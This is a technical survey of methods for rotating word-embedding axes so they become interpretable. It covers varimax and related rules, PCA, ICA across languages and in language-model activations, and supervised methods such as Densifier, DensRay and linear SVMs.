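A rotation of 300 axes has 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 free angles, too many to try out systematically. Park and colleagues used gradient projection, which Jennrich (2003) describes in general form in *Derivative Free Gradient Projection Algorithms for Rotation*. The method starts from some orthogonal matrix T, often the identity matrix, which leaves the axes where they are. The program computes the gradient G, a table of how f responds to a small change in each entry of T. It then takes a small step downhill to T − αG, where α is the step size.

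After this step the matrix is usually no longer orthogonal, so the program replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Code for quartimax on R-Forge, a site for statistical software, does this by factoring the new matrix into UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D only stretches, and then dropping D. If f has not fallen enough, the program halves α and tries again. It stops when no small rotation would lower f noticeably. The oblique version, from Jennrich's *A Simple General Method for Oblique Rotation*, only has to rescale each column to length 1, because the new axes can be at any angle to each other.

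The method finds a place where f is level, which need not be the lowest point. In the example with countries and jobs, turning the axes by an angle θ gives a sum of fourth powers of

1.5 − 0.5 cos 4θ.

At θ = 0 the sum is 1, its minimum, but the slope is also zero, so a program that started exactly on the given axes would stop at once and return them. Starting from 10°, where the sum is 1.12, it would increase the sum until it reached the correct answer at 45°.

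Real data will rarely begin at such an exact balance, but with many axes there can be several rotations that score better than all nearby ones without being the best overall. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) criticises gradient projection for depending heavily on the starting point, and computes all the solutions algebraically instead. Jennrich, however, found that quartimin, the oblique relative of quartimax, tends to give the same result from different starting points. A common precaution is to run the search from several random starts and keep the best result. Park and colleagues do not mention doing this, so their rotations may not be the best even by the criteria they used.

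### Results on word vectors

Park and colleagues applied the four rules, in orthogonal and oblique form, to skip-gram and GloVe vectors trained on English Wikipedia. The table shows the distance ratio at the positive end of the axes. A higher ratio is better.

| | Skip-gram, orthogonal | Skip-gram, oblique | GloVe, orthogonal | GloVe, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 1.248 | 1.225 |
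| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 1.289 | 1.222 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 1.261 | 1.174 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.081 |

The original axes scored 1.258 for skip-gram and 1.095 for GloVe, so the first three rules improved on them in every column. Skip-gram vectors with 50, 100 and 200 axes also improved after rotation. The word lists are more persuasive than the ratios. Park and colleagues picked five axes at random from the skip-gram vectors after an orthogonal parsimax rotation. One has "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet" at the top, another has "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter", and a third has "pennsylvania, ohio, maryland, philadelphia, illinois". The fourth is about cell biology, and the fifth has words such as "that" and "which". All five make sense, compared with about one in five before the rotation. ICA gives similar lists, such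 as an axis with "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023).

Rotation does not change the information in the vectors. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) contrast this with two-dimensional plots of embeddings, which discard most of the dimensions.

Factor parsimony did worst everywhere because the table has about 1,000 words for each axis. With κ = 1, this makes the smallest possible penalty on the axis totals about 1,000 times the largest possible value of P. The rule still scores readable axes better than others with equal totals, but the difference is so small that a program can easily stop before it has much effect. Crawford and Ferguson's table had only six tests for each factor, and there factor parsimony came close to a good rotation by hand.

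Park and colleagues also varied κ more finely, using oblique rotations and scoring whichever end of each axis had the larger values. For skip-gram, the ratio stayed near 2.0 up to κ = 10⁻⁴, then fell to 1.81 at 0.01 and 1.25 at 0.1. For GloVe, it fell from 1.43 to 1.10 by κ = 0.01. The correlation with human similarity ratings barely changed for either model, so a poor choice of κ makes the axes harder to interpret without much effect on similarity.

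This experiment also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. Raising κ from 0 to 10⁻¹⁵ should make no practical difference, yet the ratio rose from 1.997 to 2.046 for skip-gram and fell from 1.442 to 1.379 for GloVe. The random choice of intruders could cause such shifts, or the search could have stopped in a different place. The gaps between the first three rules in the orthogonal GloVe column are no larger than this, so they don't establish a ranking. Parsimax's lead of about 0.12 on skip-gram is harder to attribute to noise. Crawford and Ferguson would not have predicted this lead, because they recommended parsimax to researchers who know how many factors to rotate and varimax to those who don't, and the choice of 300 axes for an embedding isn't based on a known number of factors in language.

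Orthogonal rotations beat oblique ones in all eight comparisons in the table. This is surprising, because an oblique transformation has fewer constraints and can usually reach a simpler structure. Thurstone preferred oblique axes because real factors are often correlated, as meanings such as "country" and "city" are likely to be. But oblique transformations change the distances used in the ratio, so the two groups of scores are not fully comparable. The advantage also depends on which end of an axis is scored. At the end with the larger values, skip-gram's varimax scores are 2.004 for the orthogonal version and 2.022 for the oblique one. Orthogonal parsimax still has a large lead, at 2.442 against 1.993, and orthogonal factor parsimony a smaller one, at 1.384 against 1.171.

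### Two ends of one axis

All the rules in the family use squared coordinates, so they treat −0.8 the same as 0.8. An axis can therefore have one group of words at its positive end and an unrelated group at its negative end. This problem does not arise in topic models because their values are probabilities, which are never negative. Zobnin notes that one has to consider both signs with word embeddings.

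Park and colleagues found that the two ends of an axis are about equally readable on average. For parsimax, the ratio is 1.596 at the positive ends and 1.499 at the negative ends. But the same axis rarely scores well at both. Across the 300 axes, the correlation between the two ends' ratios is −0.729 for parsimax, −0.431 for varimax and −0.452 for quartimax. That is why the parsimax score rises to 2.442 when only the end with the larger values is counted on each axis. The remaining ends must then score below the original axes, which score 1.258.

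Geometry explains at least part of this. If two word vectors of length 1 are at right angles and have values a and b on some axis, then a² + b² cannot exceed 1. When a word at one end has a value of 0.9, an unrelated word at the other end can reach at most 0.44 in size. Both can reach 0.71, as on the first given axis in the example with countries and jobs, but they can both go higher only if the words point in partly opposite directions. Since larger values tend to come with higher distance ratios, a very readable group at one end leaves less room for another at the opposite end.

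Some axes do have a recognisable group at each end. The table gives three of the five top words at each end of four axes from the parsimax rotation of skip-gram:

| Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|
| depends, rely, focused | on, upon, onto |
| years, weeks, days | many, several, ago |
| criticizes, criticized, excelled | october, july, april |
| were, recently, had | largest, oldest, tallest |

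In the first two rows, words from opposite ends often stand next to each other in a sentence, as in "rely on" and "many years". This is probably because skip-gram gives each word a separate context vector. It predicts "on" near "rely" when the product of the word vector of "rely" and the context vector of "on" is high. The word vectors of "rely" and "on" need not be similar, and it can even help if they are opposed, because "rely" often has "on" beside it but seldom another "rely". An axis of this kind reflects a single fact about grammar, with verbs at one end and the prepositions they take at the other.

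The last two rows have no such link. Months are not the opposite of criticism, so the third axis is better read as two separate meanings, distinguished by sign, than as a scale from one to the other. Sharing an axis causes few problems as long as no word needs both meanings, and few words name both a month and an act of criticism. In principle, 300 axes could carry 600 meanings this way. But the strong negative correlation between the ends suggests that the number of clear meanings is much closer to 300, and that a label for a rotated axis should usually name one of its ends.

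## Which rotation is the right one: variance, simple structure or independence?

Varimax chooses axes by simple structure, PCA by variance, and ICA by statistical independence. These rules can give very different axes for the same vectors, so a reader needs some reason to trust one of them. A good reason would be that its axes reappear when someone retrains the model or trains another one on a different language.

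### Ordering the axes by variance

Zobnin wanted a standard orientation for word embeddings and began with a score for a single axis. Let every word vector have length 1, and let wᵢₖ be the value of word i on axis k. The score is

Iₖ = Σ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all pairs of words i and j.

Two similar words raise the score if they lie on the same side of the axis and lower it if they lie on opposite sides. Write M for the matrix WᵀW. Then Iₖ is the kth entry on the diagonal of M². A rotation Q turns M² into QᵀM²Q, and the total over all axes becomes

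tr(QᵀM²Q) = tr(M²QQᵀ) = tr(M²),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The total is the same for every rotation, and so is the average. A rotation can only move score from some axes to others.

PCA moves as much as possible to the front. Its first axis has the highest score that any direction can have, its second the highest among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Each principal axis has a singular value, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and the axis's score is the fourth power of that number. (Strictly, PCA subtracts the average vector first. Zobnin describes scaling the vectors to length 1 but not this step, so the first axis may partly reflect what all words have in common.)

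The two-dimensional example of countries and jobs shows how this works. The table compares the given axes with the readable ones, which are at 45° to them.

| | Given axes | Turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Three countries, one job: Zobnin's scores | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 |
| Three countries, one job: sum of fourth powers | 2 | 4 |
| Two countries, two jobs: Zobnin's scores | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Two countries, two jobs: sum of fourth powers | 2 | 4 |

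With three countries and one job, the turn concentrates the score on the country axis, which is the rotation PCA would choose. With two of each, the groups are just as distinct, but both axes score 4 at every rotation, so variance can't identify the axes that separate them. In both cases, the turn doubles the sum of fourth powers, which varimax is designed to increase.

In real Russian embeddings, the leading principal axes mostly capture broad divisions of the vocabulary. Zobnin found axes for function words, foreign words, surnames, grammatical endings, capital letters and words from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In a model trained on books, one axis appears to run from words typical of formal prose, such as "consequently", to words typical of novels, such as "whispered". An axis has high variance only if many words have sizeable values on it, so a narrow topic like cars is unlikely to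 be among the leading axes.

### Training the model twice

To test whether these axes recur, Zobnin took two fastText models trained on Russian Wikipedia, with 100 axes each, and rotated both to their principal axes. FastText is a relative of skip-gram that also uses pieces of words. Zobnin combined the top and bottom words of each axis into one set, because the sign of a principal axis is arbitrary. A program then paired axes across the two models by how many words they shared, starting with the best match.

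The leading axes shared many words, and each had nearly the same position in both models, but axes further down the list no longer agreed. The two models had almost identical singular values, but the later values within each model were very close to one another. This is like the example of two countries and two jobs, where any rotation is as good as any other. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the vectors can rotate their axes a long way. PCA therefore gives a stable orientation for the first part of the space and a nearly arbitrary one for the rest, even if the rest contains distinct groups of words.

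### Why other scores can rise

Zobnin's proof seems to conflict with the results of Park and colleagues, whose rotations raised the average distance ratio. The two are compatible because Zobnin's score is quadratic, meaning it depends on products of two coordinates from the same axis. A word's squared coordinates always add up to the square of its length, so whatever one axis gains, another must lose. Replacing the dot products with people's ratings of word similarity wouldn't change this, because for any table of similarities J the total is tr(WᵀJW), which is also the same for all rotations.

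Fourth powers have no such fixed total, as the example with countries and jobs shows. The distance ratio depends only on each axis's top five words, and a rotation can bring better words to the top of many axes at once. Zobnin's plot of the scores uses only the top 50 and bottom 50 words of each axis, so the proof does not apply to it either. The theorem is correct, but it covers only one measure of interpretability and does not limit how readable the average axis can become.

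### From uncorrelated to independent axes

PCA makes the axes uncorrelated, while ICA aims to make them independent, so that a word's value on one axis carries no information about its value on another. Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, explain ICA with a party where several people talk at once. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices from the recordings alone. In symbols, x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the voices and A the unknown mixing proportions. In an embedding, the given axes correspond to the microphones, and the hope is that the voices correspond to features of meaning.

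The computation has three steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average vector from every word vector. Call the result X.
2. Whiten it: rotate to the principal axes and divide each axis by its standard deviation. This gives Z = XUD⁻¹, where the columns of U are the principal directions and D holds the standard deviations. Every axis now has variance 1, and no two are correlated.
3. Find an orthogonal matrix R that makes the distribution of values on each axis of S = ZR as different as possible from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution.

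After the second step, variance can't help choose a rotation, because it is the same in every direction. The shape of the distribution can still differ between directions. One measure of shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with more extreme values usually has a higher one. Excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3. In a figure by Honkela and colleagues, rotating a cloud of points leaves the variance along the horizontal axis at about 0.09, while the kurtosis falls from 2.4 to 1.9.

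Suppose 1% of words have some feature, such as being a car brand, and the rest do not. The feature's excess kurtosis is about 95. Now let an axis mix several independent features, each with variance 1, using weights a₁, a₂, … whose squares add up to 1. Its excess kurtosis is

a₁⁴κ₁ + a₂⁴κ₂ + …,

where κ₁, κ₂, … are the excess kurtoses of the features. An equal mixture of two such features has 47.5, and an equal mixture of 300 has 0.3, which is hard to tell from a normal distribution. This is the central limit theorem at work: sums of many independent quantities tend towards the normal distribution. It may also explain why Şenel and colleagues found that most GloVe axes were close to normal. To undo the mixing, ICA looks for the least normal directions.

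The usual program, FastICA, replaces kurtosis with the average of log cosh s, which is less sensitive to extreme values, and compares that average with the one for a normal distribution. The order and sign of the resulting axes are arbitrary, so *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, by Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, flips each axis to make its longer tail positive and sorts the axes by how lopsided their values are. Many studies also rescale each word's new vector to length 1, so that its largest coordinates can summarize its meaning. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, "ultraviolet" has large values on axes labelled chemistry, biology, space, spectrum and virology.

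Whitening changes the cosines between vectors because it divides the axes by different numbers. In tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues on 300-axis skip-gram vectors, it lowered average accuracy on analogies from 0.62 to 0.54. A user who wants to keep the cosines of the centred vectors can apply R to the principal axes without dividing by the standard deviations. This is a true rotation, and although the new axes may no longer be independent, they still concentrate much of the information in a few coordinates per word. When Yamagiwa and colleagues set all but each word's ten largest coordinates to zero, accuracy was 0.41 on these axes, 0.19 on the principal axes and 0.13 on the original ones.

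### Why Gaussian data have no preferred axes

ICA fails completely if the hidden features are themselves Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1 have a joint density proportional to

e^(−x²/2) × e^(−y²/2) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2).

Since x² + y² is the squared distance from the centre, the density is the same in every direction. The coordinates therefore remain independent and Gaussian after any rotation, so no amount of data could reveal which axes produced the points.

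Rohe and Zeng base their defence of varimax on a result James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. The old objection to rotating factors therefore holds only for Gaussian factors. Thurstone had already noticed the difference when he plotted factors in pairs. He trusted a rotation only if the points formed two streaks running out from the centre, and wrote that a round cloud was unconvincing wherever the axes were drawn. Rohe and Zeng made the same kind of plot from a table recording which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The principal components show streaks at odd angles, and varimax aligns the streaks with the axes.

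### When varimax and ICA coincide

The varimax criterion is the variance of the squared entries in each column. On whitened data, the average squared entry in every column is 1, so only the average fourth power, which is the kurtosis, can change. Varimax after whitening is therefore a form of ICA that maximizes total kurtosis.

Whitening also removes the differences between the Crawford–Ferguson rules. They differ only in κ, which sets the penalty for axes with unequal totals of squared coordinates. After whitening, every total equals the number of words, so κ has no effect. When Yamagiwa and colleagues tried quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony on whitened vectors, all four gave a distance ratio of 1.26. Park and colleagues found large differences because they rotated unwhitened vectors.

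Rohe and Zeng prove that PCA followed by varimax recovers the hidden features, apart from their order and sign, under four conditions. Applied to word embeddings, the first two are that each word's features are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the features within a word are independent of one another. Each feature must also have variance 1, which is only a convention about units, and be leptokurtic, meaning that its kurtosis is above 3. If the data are noisy, the estimates approach the true values as the table grows.

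The last condition, that the features be leptokurtic, is the easiest to meet. Rohe and Zeng show that any feature that is exactly zero for more than five sixths of the words, but not for all of them, is leptokurtic. A yes-or-no feature is leptokurtic if fewer than about 21% of words have it, or more than 79%. So the simple structure that Thurstone wanted for clear interpretation is also roughly what makes the rotation recoverable. This is the best argument for varimax, but it covers only varimax on principal components with equal variances, whereas Park and colleagues applied varimax directly to word vectors.

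Independence is a less plausible assumption. A word that names a country is unlikely to name a job as well, so a high value on a country axis makes a high value on a job axis less likely. Rohe and Zeng consider the extreme case, in which every item belongs to exactly one group, and show that varimax still finds the groups without the centring step. Real vocabularies combine exclusive categories with features that overlap freely, and neither result covers that mixture. ICA always returns the most independent axes it can find, even if they are not truly independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* studies the dependence that remains between these axes.

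The number of factors matters too. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) derive conditions under which varimax succeeds or fails as the number of factors grows or their kurtosis approaches 3. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) changes the search method, computing the rotation matrix one row at a time.

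In the tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues, FastICA had a distance ratio of 1.57 and varimax had 1.26, although the two should give similar axes on the same whitened vectors if varimax is a form of ICA. PCA had 1.13, and unrotated whitened vectors had 1.04. The comparison is fair because all four sets of axes have the same distances between words, although the ratio still favours axes with large values, as explained earlier. FastICA and varimax probably differ because they treat extreme words differently. A value of 20 adds 160,000 to varimax's sum of fourth powers but only about 19 to FastICA's sum of log cosh, so a few outliers can determine a varimax axis. An incomplete search may also contribute, since ICA's ratio rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000.

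### The same axes in seven languages

Yamagiwa and colleagues then asked whether ICA finds the same axes in embeddings trained separately. They took fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 300 axes and 50,000 words per language, and ran ICA on each language separately. Only afterwards did they use dictionaries to compare the axes. For English and Spanish, they calculated the correlation between each English axis and each Spanish one across 11,965 translation pairs. They then paired the axes in descending order of correlation.

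The matched ICA axes correlated clearly, while most other pairs had correlations near zero. The best matches across all seven languages included axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. Choosing the best of 90,000 correlations would produce some matches even between meaningless axes. As a control, Yamagiwa and colleagues put the principal axes through the same procedure, and these matched much less well.

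With many axes and few words, ICA will also find unusual distributions in pure noise. That is unlikely here because there were about 170 words for each axis, and noise would not produce an axis for ships in seven languages. Every ICA axis in every language also had a kurtosis above 3. The median excess kurtosis was 30 in English and 12 in Chinese.

A translation test measures how closely the languages' axes agree. After matching the axes, the program translated each English word as the nearest word in the other language. Least squares and Procrustes had the advantage of fitting a transformation to known translations. Least squares could use any linear transformation, while Procrustes could use only an orthogonal one. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. "Scrambled" means that each language's vectors first went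 through a separate random linear transformation.

| | Standard fastText | Standard, scrambled | MUSE fastText | MUSE, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Procrustes | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA axes, matched | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| PCA axes, matched | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

ICA does far better than PCA, and scrambling hardly affects it. The theory predicts this, because whitening reduces any invertible linear transformation to a rotation, which the last step of ICA then removes. But if all 300 axes were the same in every language, matching them should translate words almost as well as a fitted transformation. Matching scores 19.5% and the fitted transformation 85%, which suggests that many axes match only loosely or not at all, so the word "universal" in the title is too strong.

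MUSE is a collection of fastText vectors already aligned across languages, and Yamagiwa and colleagues think this is why ICA does better on it. That is doubtful, because ICA still scores 43.3% in the scrambled column, where the alignment has been destroyed. The MUSE vectors must resemble one another more closely for some other reason, perhaps the text they were trained on.

### Other models, and images

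The same method can compare different kinds of model. BERT is a language model that gives a word a different vector in every sentence. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA on 100,000 BERT vectors and matched 300 of the 768 axes to those of English fastText. The matches were again good for ICA and poor for PCA. On the BERT axis for ships and the sea, "shore" has a high value where it means the edge of the land and a value close to zero in "shore up". The axis seems to respond to the word's meaning and not just its spelling.

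For images, they ran ICA on the vectors that five image models produced for 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They used the class names to link the pictures to fastText. One shared axis has high values for pictures of bottles and beer in several of the image models, and for the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine" in fastText. The reference model came from CLIP, which learns from images and text together, so its agreement with word vectors is not surprising. The other image models are better evidence, and two of them, ResMLP and Swin, also matched fastText well.

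### Axes that contain only noise

ICA returns as many axes as the user asks for, up to the number in the original embedding. If the data contain fewer independent features than that, the remaining axes hold noise. To estimate how common this is, Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, ran ICA on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors trained mostly on news, and one annotator read the top words at both ends of every axis. On 378 axes only one end had a clear meaning, on 15 both did, and on 119 neither did. Sport accounted for 35 of the 378, numbers for 28 and countries for 26.

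They also ran ICA twice on the same vectors from different random starts. Axes that the annotator could label usually had a close counterpart in the second run, and the others usually did not. Rerunning ICA is therefore a practical check, and an axis that does not reappear is suspect. This test is weaker than Zobnin's because both runs use the same embedding.

Musil and Mareček show that the features can be combined. In vectors trained on fiction, they multiplied each word's value on an axis for sound by its value on an axis for animals. The top words were "growl", "barking" and "purr". Multiplying the values for sound and doors gave "click", "clang" and "creak". A product is high only if a word has both features, so the two axes work like separate terms in one search.

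But an axis can be stable and readable without capturing meaning. When Musil and Mareček averaged BERT's vectors for each word over many sentences, most ICA axes grouped words that shared a fragment of spelling. BERT splits rare words into fragments, and a shared fragment leaves a strong, non-Gaussian trace in the average. ICA finds non-Gaussian directions, so it picks up spelling fragments as easily as topics.

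### ICA inside language models

Researchers have since applied ICA to the internal activations of large language models. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) reports an axis for grammar in Llama 3 70B. Liu and Han (2026) used ICA on a larger scale, with a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In all three models, activations were nearly normally distributed along random directions and far from normal along the ICA axes. The directions learned by sparse autoencoders fell in between, although the autoencoders were not trained to find non-normal directions.

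Standard ICA often fails to converge on GPT-2's raw activations, because a few activations are extremely long and a few axes never settle. It met the usual stopping rule in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 raised this to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its axes had settled raised it to 10. For the other two layers, Liu and Han reduced the number of axes.

They then drew 50 axes at random from each model. Annotators labeled 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. This looks much better than the result of Musil and Mareček, who found no meaning in almost a quarter of their axes. However, Liu and Han drew only from axes that had settled, which probably removed many of the noisy ones. The labels that held up on new sentences included broad themes as well as single words. An axis for video game language had a value of 16.4 in a sentence about a tank and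 healers, and −0.3 in a sentence of the same form about a manager and a team.

Liu and Han also measured how much of the preceding text an axis needs before it responds. Axes with higher kurtosis tended to need less, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The axis for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only the word itself, while an axis for repeated section headings has an excess kurtosis of 23 and needs about eight tokens (words or word pieces). Sorting ICA axes by how far their distributions are from normal therefore tends to rank detectors for single words above patterns that depend on context.

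## How can labelled words put a chosen property on a single axis?

Varimax and ICA choose axes by the shape of the data. Someone who wants to know how positive or negative each word is must search the resulting axes for one about sentiment, and there may not be one. With a list of words labelled for a chosen property, one can instead rotate the embedding to concentrate that property in one or a few axes, called an ultradense subspace.

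### Densifier

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, introduced a program called Densifier that learns such a rotation. Its input is an embedding and a list of words with the label +1 or −1, for example for positive and negative sentiment. Let q be the axis, a vector of length 1, so that a word w has the value q·w on it. The program forms pairs of labelled words v and w and minimises

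−α Σ |q·(v − w)| + (1 − α) Σ |q·(v − w)|.

The first sum runs over pairs with different labels, such as "war" and "peace", and pushes them apart on the axis. The second runs over pairs with the same label, such as "like" and "peace", and pulls them together. α, between 0 and 1, sets the weights of the two sums. The two positive words, "like" and "peace", can remain as far apart as before on all the other axes.

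The axis q is part of a full orthogonal matrix Q, so the rotation preserves every cosine between word vectors. Gradient descent adjusts Q using small batches of pairs. After each step, the program restores orthogonality as gradient projection does for varimax, by factoring Q into USVᵀ and dropping the stretching part S. Rothe and colleagues start with steps so large that the resulting matrix is practically a new random rotation each time. As the steps shrink, the loss drops steeply within about 50 iterations and then levels off. Training takes less than five minutes.

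Densifier can handle several properties at once by giving each its own axis. Rothe and colleagues arbitrarily chose axis 1 for sentiment, axis 11 for concreteness and axis 21 for word frequency. The axes must be at right angles, which suits largely unrelated properties. In embeddings trained on Google News, the words at the concrete end include "tree", "truck" and "kitchen", and those at the abstract end include "fundamental", "obvious" and "legitimate". The top ten concrete words are all nouns and nine of the top ten abstract words are adjectives, so the axis seems to measure part of speech as well as concreteness.

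### How well the axis predicts new words

The labels have only two values, but the axis gives every word in the vocabulary a number. Rothe and colleagues tested these numbers with Kendall's τ, which is the share of test-word pairs that the axis puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. One task in SemEval 2015, a competition for language software, was to predict the strength of sentiment of 1,315 words and phrases. Densifier scored 0.654, compared with 0.626 for the competition's winner, and it still scored 0.627 with only 77 labelled words. The words it ranked as most positive on Twitter included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the training list contained no hashtags.

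Densifier's lead over the competition winner is less secure than its score of 0.626 suggests. Dufter and Schütze (2019) reran Densifier on the SemEval words in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*. They removed any overlap between training and test words, ignored neutral words and obtained 0.600. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the word lists differ, but some of the original score may have come from test words that were also in the training set.

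Rothe and colleagues also used small ultradense subspaces as input to a neural network that classified texts as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the network's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

| Axes per word | F1, English tweets | Tweets processed per second | F1, Czech film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
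| 400 (original) | 0.623 | 4 | 0.802 |
| 40 | 0.620 | 85 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 0.608 | 178 | 0.769 |

Four axes work almost as well as 400 on the tweets but somewhat worse on the film reviews. The network also received scores from sentiment word lists as a separate input, which may have made up for some of the information the smaller vectors lost.

For predicting the sentiment of single words, one axis worked as well as many. When Rothe and colleagues kept only the first axes of the original embedding, accuracy began to fall once fewer than 200 remained. With principal components, it began to fall once fewer than 100 remained. Training a small embedding from the start worked less well than condensing a large one. Word2vec vectors with 60 axes gave a τ of 0.568, compared with 0.661 for the single best axis of a 400-axis embedding.

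Word frequency scored much lower, with a τ of 0.361 in English and 0.460 in French. Rothe and colleagues suggest that embeddings contain little information about frequency because they are trained to model a word's contexts, and a rare word can occur in the same contexts as a common one. The test was also unusually demanding, because the labels only separated the 2,000 most frequent words from words at ranks 20,000 to 22,000, but the test required the right order within the top 5,000. On the other hand, some test words were also training words, and frequency had a higher maximum score. A perfect frequency ranking would score 1, while the usual correction for ties limits τ to about 0.71 on a list with two equally common labels. Sentiment in English news scored 0.622 on a list with only two labels, much closer to its limit.

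### DensRay: the same axis without a search

Dufter and Schütze replaced the absolute values in Densifier's formula with squares, which makes the search unnecessary. Write d for the difference v − w, as a column of numbers. Then (q·d)² = qᵀddᵀq, where ddᵀ is the square table of products of d's entries. The vector q is the same in every term, so one can collect everything else into a single matrix:

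A = a Σ ddᵀ − b Σ ddᵀ,

with the first sum over pairs with different labels, the second over pairs with the same label, and a and b as their weights. The problem is now to maximise qᵀAq over all vectors q of length 1.

The matrix A is symmetric, so it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, directions that A only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. If q has coordinates c₁, c₂, … along these directions and the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …, then

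qᵀAq = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

The squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is highest when all the weight is on the largest eigenvalue, so the best axis is the corresponding eigenvector. Dufter and Schütze call this method DensRay.

Suppose there are two positive words at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and two negative words at (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The four differences between a positive and a negative word are (0, 2), (2, 2), (−2, 2) and (0, 2). The average of ddᵀ over these pairs has 2 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both pairs of words with the same label have the difference (2, 0), up to sign, so their average has 4 and 0 on the diagonal. Subtracting gives

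A = [−2 0; 0 4].

The eigenvalues are −2 for the first axis and 4 for the second, so the method chooses the second axis. It separates the positive words from the negative ones, while the first axis separates only words with the same label.

A short calculation shows what DensRay computes in general. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average vectors of the two groups, and let S₊ and S₋ be their covariance matrices, which describe the spread within each group. The average of ddᵀ over pairs with different labels is

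S₊ + S₋ + (m₊ − m₋)(m₊ − m₋)ᵀ.

If the groups are equally large and each word also forms a pair with itself, the average over pairs with the same label is S₊ + S₋. The spreads cancel, leaving

A = (m₊ − m₋)(m₊ − m₋)ᵀ,

and the top eigenvector of this matrix points along m₊ − m₋. So with balanced labels, DensRay's axis is simply the line from the average negative word to the average positive word. In the example, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). (Pairing words with themselves changes the diagonal of A to 0 and 4, but the second axis still wins.)

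Dufter and Schütze propose using the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue as a further axis for the same property. But when the labels are balanced, all eigenvalues except the largest are zero, so there is no second-best axis to choose.

### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups of points. The direction perpendicular to this boundary can also serve as an axis. Dufter and Schütze compared all three methods on eight tests with unseen words. The table gives Kendall's τ for six of the tests and the average for all eight.

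| Test | Densifier | DensRay | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Czech | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.585 |
| Sentiment, German | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| Sentiment, Spanish | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| Sentiment, French | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.565 |
| Sentiment, English news | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| Concreteness, English | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Average of all eight | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.618 |

Densifier and DensRay perform about equally well, as expected from two versions of the same objective, but DensRay is more reliable. Dufter and Schütze drew 40 random subsets of the concreteness list at several sizes, and at 512 and 2,048 words at least one run of Densifier did far worse than the rest. The drop disappeared when they left out the step that makes the matrix orthogonal again.

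The SVM's lead is large in French and almost zero for English news. The reason is probably how the methods use the labelled words. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that an SVM's boundary depends mainly on the words at the edges of the two groups, while an average depends on every word. If the positive words also happen to be more formal, the line between the averages tilts towards formality. A classifier can correct for this tilt if it causes mistakes near the boundary. But for analogies, where the two groups might be singular and plural nouns, Dufter and Schütze found DensRay slightly better than the SVM.

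### Arithmetic along the axis

Opposites such as "hate" and "love" occur in similar contexts and therefore have similar vectors. Rothe and Schütze (2016), in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*, used Densifier to work on the difference between them separately. Let u be a word's vector after the rotation, and let p be the same vector with every coordinate except the one for sentiment set to zero. They define

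antonym = the word nearest to u − 2p,

neutral version = the word nearest to u − p.

The first formula reverses the sign of the sentiment value and leaves everything else unchanged, which should turn "hate" into "love". The second sets the value to zero and turns "greasy" into "oleaginous". Adding other multiples of p gives a range of words. For "politician", the range in Google News runs from "hypocrite" through "legislator" to "statesman" and "thinker". On Twitter, it starts with "corrupt" and "coward".

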